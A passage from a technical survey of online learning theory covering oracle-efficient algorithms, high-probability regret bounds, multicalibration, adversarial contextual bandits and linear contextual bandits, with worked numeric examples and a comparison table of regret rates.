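The noise makes the oracle's task harder than it would be with the original labels. For T = 10,000, it reverses the preferred label of about 47 per cent of past inputs and gives all past inputs unequal weights. Even if some hypothesis fits every true label, the oracle therefore has to find the best hypothesis for data that no hypothesis fits perfectly, so a routine that only detects perfect fits would not be enough.

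The theorem gives no fast algorithm for a class where minimisation on noisy labels is hard. However, the oracle does not have to return a hypothesis. The learner could call a value oracle, which returns only the lowest perturbed loss, once with a penalty of 1 for predicting 0 at x_t and once with a penalty of 1 for predicting 1. It would then predict the label that was not penalised in the call that returned the lower value.

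The learner also needs to know T to set λ. It can avoid this requirement by guessing T, then doubling the guess and restarting whenever the game runs longer than guessed. This increases the bound by only a constant factor.

### Real-valued predictions

The proof depends on having two labels. At each input, it uses the gap between the best hypothesis that predicts 0 and the best that predicts 1. Real-valued hypotheses can differ by any amount, so there is no single gap to use. Buzaglo and Hazan leave this case open and suggest that it may require a different algorithm or oracle.

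Voitovych and colleagues have a partial answer for convex losses that change by no more than the prediction does. In round t, their learner draws t independent sets of noise, finds the leader for each and averages the t predictions. This takes about 50 million oracle calls for T = 10,000. For classes whose fat-shattering dimension at scale α grows only like d ln(1/α), the regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

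For richer classes, with dimension of order α^(−p), the method's regret is of order T^((2p+1)/(2p+2)), up to logarithms. This improves on the 2024 method for p below 1. At p = 1/2, the exponent falls from 3/4 to 2/3. For p above 1, the 2024 method has the better rate. Nondecreasing functions on [0,1] have p = 1, and both methods give T^(3/4), although a learner that can sample from D achieves order √T up to logarithms.

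### A high-probability bound and its first use

Buzaglo and Hazan bound only the average regret. If a learner has to run many copies of the algorithm at once, it needs all of them to perform well in the same game. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

√(T(d ln(eT) + ln(1/δ))) · ln²(2T).

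This compares the learner's average prediction in each round, given the past, with the best hypothesis, so it leaves out the randomness of the learner's own draws. The oracle may return any hypothesis whose score is within 1 of the best.

The proof keeps the potential argument but does not take expectations at the end. The same tail bound shows that most histories have small disagreement regions. Freedman's inequality, a concentration bound that is tighter when the variance is small, then shows that the actual inputs do not fall in those regions much more often than expected.

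Okoroafor uses the result to learn multicalibrated predictors, whose forecasts must be calibrated within every group in a large class, such as patients in each age range at each clinic. The algorithm learns from i.i.d. samples, but the errors it feeds back to its internal learners depend on the forecasts it has made so far. Each internal learner therefore faces a hybrid problem, with random inputs and feedback that it must treat as adversarial.

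To reach error ε on a class of groups with VC dimension d, the algorithm needs on the order of d/ε³ samples and d/ε⁶ oracle calls, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier oracle-efficient algorithms needed at least on the order of 1/ε⁷ samples, ignoring their dependence on the class. For ε = 0.1, 1/ε³ is 1,000 and 1/ε⁷ is 10 million.

Slow algorithms that list the groups, or a finite cover of them, need only about 1/ε³ + d/ε² samples. Okoroafor proved that learners restricted to polynomially many oracle calls cannot match this in general. When d lies between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε, these learners need on the order of d/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. In this problem, replacing the list with an oracle saves computation but requires more samples, whereas in the hybrid setting it increases the regret by at most logarithmic factors.

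## 2009 to 2026: observing only the loss of the chosen action

If the phone company can make each customer one of several offers, it sees how the customer responds to that offer but not how they would have responded to the others. In the settings described so far, the learner sees the whole loss function after each round. With two labels and a loss of 0 or 1, seeing only the loss of the chosen action is enough, because the learner can work out the label from whether its prediction was wrong. With more actions, or with losses anywhere between 0 and 1, the learner must sometimes choose an action just to find out its loss.

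This problem is called a contextual bandit. After x_t arrives, the adversary chooses a loss c_t(a) between 0 and 1 for each of K actions a. The learner chooses a probability q_t(a) for each action, draws an action A_t from these probabilities, and incurs the loss c_t(A_t), which is the only loss it observes. Each of the N hypotheses in H now maps inputs to actions, and regret is defined as before.

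If the losses are random too, an optimisation oracle is enough for low regret. In 2007 Langford and Zhang achieved regret of order T^(2/3)·(K log N)^(1/3), and later algorithms reached √(KT log N). These methods learn how losses depend on inputs and actions, but adversarial losses may not follow a stable pattern that can be learned.

### Importance weighting

The learner can estimate all K losses from the one it sees by dividing that loss by the probability of its choice:

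ĉ_t(a) = c_t(a)/q_t(a) if A_t = a, and 0 otherwise.

The learner chooses a with probability q_t(a), so the average of ĉ_t(a) is exactly c_t(a). This technique is called importance weighting. Its drawback is that the variance of ĉ_t(a), which is c_t(a)²·(1/q_t(a) − 1), is large for actions the learner rarely chooses. Suppose the company has three offers, each with a loss of 0.5.

| Offer | Probability q | Estimate if chosen | Variance | q × mean squared estimate |
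|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The variance for offer C is more than 13 times that for offer A. But if we weight each mean square by the probability of the offer, all three offers contribute the same amount. Exp4, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues introduced in the 1990s, relies on this cancellation.

### Exp4 and Bandit-EStochAd

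Exp4 runs exponential weights on the N hypotheses, using estimated losses instead of real ones. The probability of an action is the total weight of the hypotheses that choose it, divided by the weight of all hypotheses.

The analysis again follows the total weight. In round t, this weight is multiplied by the average of exp(−ηĉ_t(h(x_t))) over the hypotheses. For x ≥ 0, exp(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2, so two averages matter. The first is the average estimate, Σ_a q_t(a)ĉ_t(a), whose mean is the learner's expected loss. The second is the average squared estimate, whose mean is

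Σ_a q_t(a) · c_t(a)²/q_t(a) = Σ_a c_t(a)² ≤ K.

If the losses do not react to the learner's actions, the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηKT/2. The best η reduces this bound to √(2KT ln N). With K = 10, N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 1,175, compared with 186 when the learner sees every loss.

In 2012 Lazaric and Munos used Exp4 to extend EStochAd to bandit feedback and infinite classes. Their Bandit-EStochAd keeps the doubling epochs and the grids of past inputs but runs Exp4 on each grid. The grid error does not change, because it depends only on how often two hypotheses choose different actions. For a class of Natarajan dimension d, the regret is of order

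√(TKd log(TK²/α)) + d log(TK²/α)

with probability at least 1 − α. The price of bandit feedback is a factor of about √K. If both players in a zero-sum game use this method, their average losses still converge to the value of the game, even though each sees only its own losses. The error after T rounds is of order √(Kd log(TK²)/T).

The published pseudocode needs a small correction. It draws a hypothesis and divides the observed loss by the probability of the action given that hypothesis. The resulting estimate is still unbiased, but whenever the learner plays an action that the drawn hypothesis did not choose, the divisor is the small exploration probability γ/K. The cancellation in Exp4 then fails, and a standard analysis gives only a bound of order T^(2/3). To get the stated bound, the learner must divide by the overall probability of the action, averaged over all hypotheses.

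Like EStochAd, this method has to store a weight for every member of a very large grid.

### Imagined losses and an optimisation oracle

The first efficient methods adapted the relaxation method, in which the learner simulates future rounds using samples from D. In 2016, Rakhlin and Sridharan's algorithm BISTRO achieved regret of order T^(3/4)·K^(1/2)·(log N)^(1/4). Later that year, *Improved Regret Bounds for Oracle-Based Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues) reduced this to (KT)^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3). *An Improved Relaxation for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem, Shin and colleagues, 2023) reduced it further to T^(2/3)·(K log N)^(1/3).

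With bandit feedback, the imagined future has to resemble the estimates the learner will use, not the real losses. The 2023 algorithm gives every action probability at least γ/K and makes all nonzero estimates the same size. After playing A_t, the learner sets ĉ_t(A_t) to K/γ with probability γc_t(A_t)/(K·q_t(A_t)), and to 0 otherwise. Averaged over the random choices of action and estimate, each action's estimate equals its true loss.

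For each imagined round, the learner draws an input from D and, with probability γ, gives one randomly chosen action a loss of 2K/γ with a random sign. It then chooses the action probabilities that are best against the worst allowed estimate for the current round. This takes K + 1 calls to a value oracle.

The regret bound has two parts. Exploration adds at most γT, and the other part is the largest total imagined loss of any hypothesis, which measures how well the class fits the noise. For any one hypothesis, an imagined loss is nonzero with probability γ/K, and its square is then 4K²/γ², so the mean square is 4K/γ. Over T rounds, the largest total among N hypotheses is about √(8KT ln N/γ). The two parts are of the same order when γ is about (K ln N/T)^(1/3), which gives the 2023 rate.

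The same calculation with larger imagined losses gives the two earlier rates. The 2016 methods put a random sign on all K actions at once, which makes the mean square K times larger and leads to (KT)^(2/3). A single imagined entry is enough, because a real estimate is nonzero for at most one action. Replacing the mean square with (K/γ)², the square of the largest possible size, gives BISTRO's T^(3/4).

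The improvement matters most when there are many actions, for example when a grid of actions approximates a continuous range. Both 2016 bounds are trivial once K reaches √T, but the 2023 bound still grows more slowly than T when K = T^0.9.

None of these methods reaches √T regret, because the learner has to simulate future rounds without knowing which actions will be rare. Exp4's loss estimates are very large only when it plays a rare action, which seldom happens, whereas the relaxation methods allow for estimates of size K/γ at every future input.

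### Learning without samples from D

Wu and colleagues carried their epoch method over to bandits in 2024, again drawing the imagined inputs from past ones. Epoch n now lasts about n^(3/2) rounds, by which time the learner has seen on the order of n^(5/2) inputs. For fixed K and N, playing the epoch costs order n, and so does the use of past inputs in place of fresh ones. There are about T^(2/5) epochs, so the total is of order T^(4/5). With the other factors, the bound is of order

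(K^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3) + K√(log K)) · T^(4/5).

In October 2026 Buzaglo and Hazan lowered the exponent to 2/3 by turning the bandit problem into binary classification. In each round, with probability γ, their learner explores by choosing an action uniformly at random, and it stores the input, the action and the loss. In all other rounds, it plays its perturbed leader's action and ignores the loss.

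The binary problem treats the pair (x, A) from an exploration round as a single input. Hypothesis h predicts 1 if it would have chosen A at x, and 0 otherwise. Predicting 1 has the observed loss c(A), and predicting 0 has loss 0. The learner can compute both losses, so it has full information. The pairs are also i.i.d., since x comes from D and A is uniform. The Gaussian perturbed leader therefore applies unchanged.

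The regret then has three parts:

- Exploration costs at most γT.
- The binary problem lasts about γT rounds and has regret of order √(γT ln N)·ln² T. The learner observes the loss of a given hypothesis with probability only γ/K per round, so this regret has to be multiplied by K/γ.
- The estimated loss of the best hypothesis may differ from its real loss. Over all N hypotheses, the largest such difference averages at most order √(KT ln N/γ) + K ln N/γ.

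The last part comes from the variance of the loss estimates. For example, if K = 10, γ = 0.1 and a hypothesis has a loss of 0.5 in some round, the estimate of that loss is 50 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is about 24.8.

Balancing the first two parts gives regret of order K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·(ln N)^(1/3)·ln^(4/3) T. The learner needs at most K value-oracle calls per round. However, the bound is useful only in long games. For K = 10 and N = 1,000, the recommended γ is 1 until T reaches about 75 million, so in any shorter game the learner would choose every action at random.

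### A square-root rate with an oracle

In November 2026, *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi) gave an oracle-based algorithm that matches the regret rate of Exp4 up to a logarithmic factor. Its expected regret is of order √(KT log(2N))·log(2KT). The learner must be able to sample from D, and the adversary must fix all its loss functions before play begins.

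The table gives the order of each oracle-efficient bound.

| Result | Samples from D | Adversary | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Sridharan | yes | knows x_t and the action probabilities | T^(3/4)·K^(1/2)·(log N)^(1/4) |
| Syrgkanis and colleagues | yes | knows x_t and the action probabilities | (KT)^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3) |
| Banihashem and colleagues | yes | knows x_t and the action probabilities | T^(2/3)·(K log N)^(1/3) |
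| Wu and colleagues | no | reacts to inputs | T^(4/5)·(K^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3) + K√(log K)) |
| Buzaglo and Hazan | no | reacts to inputs and past actions | (KT)^(2/3)·(log N)^(1/3)·log^(4/3) T |
| Banihashem and Hajiaghayi | yes | oblivious | √(KT log(2N))·log(2KT) |

The entry for the 2024 adversary follows Buzaglo and Hazan. Wu and colleagues' formal definition also lets the losses depend on past actions.

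The new algorithm is another perturbed-leader method and uses the ordinary importance-weighted estimates. Before each round it draws a fresh pool of inputs from D. The pool's size has a Poisson distribution with mean n, where n is about √(T log(2N)/K) divided by a logarithm. For K = 10, N = 1,000 and T = 100 million, the pool averages about 400 inputs, whereas the relaxation methods simulate an input for every remaining round.

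At each pool input, the learner draws a random number for every action from the Laplace distribution, whose density is e^(−|z|)/2, and multiplies it by a scale s_a(x) that depends on the input and the action. A hypothesis's score is the sum of the noise on the actions it would choose at the pool inputs, minus its estimated loss so far. When x_t arrives, the learner adds noise at x_t in the same way. It computes the probability that the highest-scoring hypothesis chooses each action, and draws its action from these probabilities, except that with probability 1/(T + 1) it picks an action uniformly at random.

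The scales are the main new idea. If the learner plays an action with probability 0.001, a loss of 1 becomes an estimate of 1,000, and noise of ordinary size could not hide such a jump. Noise of that size everywhere would ruin the learner's predictions. The algorithm therefore chooses the scales by minimising

E max over h of [score of h] + λ·E_x Σ_a ln(B/s_a(x)),

where each scale lies between 1 and B = K(T + 1). Larger scales increase the first term, because the leader can fit larger noise, but they reduce the penalty in the second. The minimum value also serves as the potential in the regret proof. When every scale is 1, the objective is at most Kn + Kλ ln B, so the potential starts no higher than that.

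### How much one round can change the leader

Apart from a small cost for exploration, a round adds at most

Σ_a c_t(a)·(p_a − p_a⁻)

to the expected regret. Here p_a is the probability that the leader chooses a at x_t. The second probability, p_a⁻, is the same quantity after the learner removes the noise at x_t and charges every hypothesis that chooses a the estimated loss c_t(a)/q_t(a). The round is harmless if the leader would probably have chosen the same action anyway.

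Banihashem and Hajiaghayi bound this change using the mutual information between the leader's identity and the noise at x_t, which is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. If it is very small, the noise had little influence on the choice of leader, so removing or shifting the noise can have little effect.

1. Consider a pool of m inputs, each with its own vector of K noise values. There are only N possible leaders, so the leader's identity carries at most ln N of information about all m vectors together.
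2. The vectors are independent of each other. The amounts of information about the separate vectors therefore add up to at most ln N.
3. All pool inputs come from D, so none is special on average. The information about any one vector is at most (ln N)/m.
4. The real input x_t also comes from D. Adding it to a pool of m − 1 inputs gives a pool of m inputs in which x_t is a typical member.
5. The pool size is random. For a Poisson distribution with mean n, the probability of m − 1 multiplied by n equals the probability of m multiplied by m. Averaging over pool sizes therefore gives a bound of exactly (ln N)/n.

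In the example with 400 pool inputs, the leader reveals on average at most 0.017 units of information about the noise at x_t. The identity of one of 1,000 hypotheses could carry at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units.

Two further steps turn this into a bound on p_a − p_a⁻. Let D_a be the part of the information that comes from cases where the leader chooses a, and let v be the estimated loss divided by the scale s_a(x_t). Charging the estimated loss has the same effect as setting the noise for action a to −v and the rest of the noise at x_t to 0. The Laplace density is log-concave, which means that its logarithm is a concave function, and the probability that a given hypothesis wins inherits this property. The winning probability at one noise value is therefore at least the geometric mean of those at any two values on either side at equal distance. This gives

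p_a − p_a⁻ ≤ 3D_a + (3/2)·p_a·min(v, 1)².

The last term could be large if the scale were much smaller than the estimated loss. Here the proof uses the fact that the scales minimise the objective. If a scale is below its upper limit B, increasing it slightly cannot lower the objective. That is possible only if the leader benefits noticeably from the noise on that action, which means that its identity reveals something about the noise. Quantitatively, p_a·min(v, 1)² is then at most (3/2)·D_a. If the scale is already at B, the same quantity is at most 2/B. In both cases,

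p_a − p_a⁻ ≤ 6D_a + 3/B.

Summing over actions and averaging over x_t gives an instability of at most 6(ln N)/n + 3K/B per round. The total over T rounds is about 6T(ln N)/n, and the starting potential adds about Kλ ln B, where λ is n times a logarithm. A larger pool makes the leader more stable but raises the starting potential. The chosen n makes both terms of order √(KT log(2N)) times one logarithmic factor.

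The pool is new in every round and independent of the past, so this argument avoids the problem that limited the 2024 method, in which the adversary had already seen the imagined inputs. But the argument also requires the pool to have the same distribution as x_t, so the learner cannot simply substitute past inputs.

### Fixed losses and the cost of finding the scales

The last step in the proof requires the adversary to fix its loss functions in advance. In that step, the smallest estimated total loss in the class must be, on average, no greater than the smallest real total loss. This holds for fixed losses but can fail when the adversary sees the learner's actions.

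For example, let H contain two constant hypotheses, one for each action, and let the learner choose its action by a fair coin flip in every round. The adversary assigns a loss of 1 to the action with the smaller estimated total so far and 0 to the other. When the learner plays the action with loss 1, that action's estimate rises by 2 and the adversary switches to the other action, so the estimated totals never differ by more than 2. The switch happens with probability 1/2 in each round, so the real totals drift apart like a random walk. For T = 10,000, the better action's real total is on average about 40 below T/2, the midpoint of the two real totals, but its estimated total is at most 1 below the midpoint of the two estimated totals.

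Buzaglo and Hazan cover such adversaries by bounding the largest difference between estimated and real losses, which is the third part of their regret. Adding this term to the 2023 bound would not change its rate. The new algorithm explores with probability only 1/(T + 1), so for it the term would be larger than T.

For K = 10 and N = 1,000, the regret bound with the proof's constants falls below T after about 2 million rounds. Without constants, the new rate falls below the 2023 rate only after about 40 billion rounds.

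Computation is a much bigger obstacle, because the scales form a function on the whole input space and the learner cannot write that function down. Instead, it minimises the objective by stochastic gradient descent, which improves a solution through many small random steps. It stores the random draws from each step and replays them whenever it needs the scale at a particular input. Each replayed step takes K value-oracle calls to find the winning action.

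The number of calls is polynomial in T, K and log N, as oracle-efficiency requires, but it grows roughly like T^30. With the paper's step counts and K = 10, N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, the bound is about 10^149 calls per round, whereas the 2023 method needs 11. The theorem therefore shows that polynomial time is enough for a square-root rate, but it does not provide a practical method.

Banihashem and Hajiaghayi developed the result in extensive exchanges with OpenAI's Astra model and formalised the main theorem in the proof checker Lean.

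### Linear losses

If the losses have a simple form, the learner may not need an oracle. Suppose each input is a vector x with p coordinates, and the loss of action a in round t is the inner product ⟨θ_(t,a), x⟩. The adversary can choose new vectors θ_(t,a) in every round. Neu and Olkhovskaya studied this problem in *Efficient and Robust Algorithms for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020).

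At any input x, the best hypothesis in hindsight chooses the action whose vectors, summed over all rounds, have the smallest inner product with x. The learner can imitate it with K weights, without listing hypotheses. At input x_t, it gives action a the weight exp(−η × the sum of past estimates ⟨θ̂_(s,a), x_t⟩).

It does need to estimate each whole vector θ_(t,a), because one observed loss has to inform its decisions at other inputs. Importance weighting corrects for how often the learner chooses an action at x_t, but not for which inputs tend to arrive. The standard estimate is

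θ̂_(t,a) = V_a⁻¹ · x_t · c_t(a) if A_t = a, and 0 otherwise,

where V_a is the average of q_t(a|x)·x·xᵀ over a fresh input x from D, and q_t(a|x) is the probability of choosing a at x. V_a is a covariance matrix of the inputs, without centring, that counts each input in proportion to how often the learner would choose a there.

With one coordinate, V_a is a number. Suppose x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, θ = 0.4, and the learner chooses the action with probability 0.5 at x = 1 and 0.2 at x = 2. Then V_a = ½(0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.65. When the learner chooses the action, the estimate is 0.62 at x = 1 and 2.46 at x = 2, and over all rounds it averages exactly 0.4. If x = 1 were three times as common as x = 2, an estimate that still used V_a = 0.65 would average only 0.35. The learner knows its own probabilities, but V_a also depends on D.

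A learner that can sample from D can approximate the inverse of V_a as closely as it needs by simulating inputs and its own choices at them. Neu and Olkhovskaya used this to obtain regret of order √(KpT), up to logarithmic factors. Running Exp4 on all label patterns of these linear hypotheses would give a larger regret bound, about K√(pT), because the logarithm of the number of patterns is of order Kp log T.

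Without such samples, the learner has to estimate V_a from past inputs. Inverting the estimate magnifies its errors in directions that the learner rarely explores, and V_a changes whenever the learner changes its probabilities. In *Bypassing the Simulator* (2023), Liu, Wei and Zimmert overcame this difficulty in a closely related model, where each round's set of available actions is a random draw from D and one loss vector applies to all of them. For a fixed dimension, their algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and it is efficient when each round offers only a few actions. Earlier efficient methods without samples achieved no better than T^(5/6). Access to D therefore does not change the exponent of T for linear losses. For general finite classes and an oracle, the best exponents in the table are 1/2 with samples from D and 2/3 without them.
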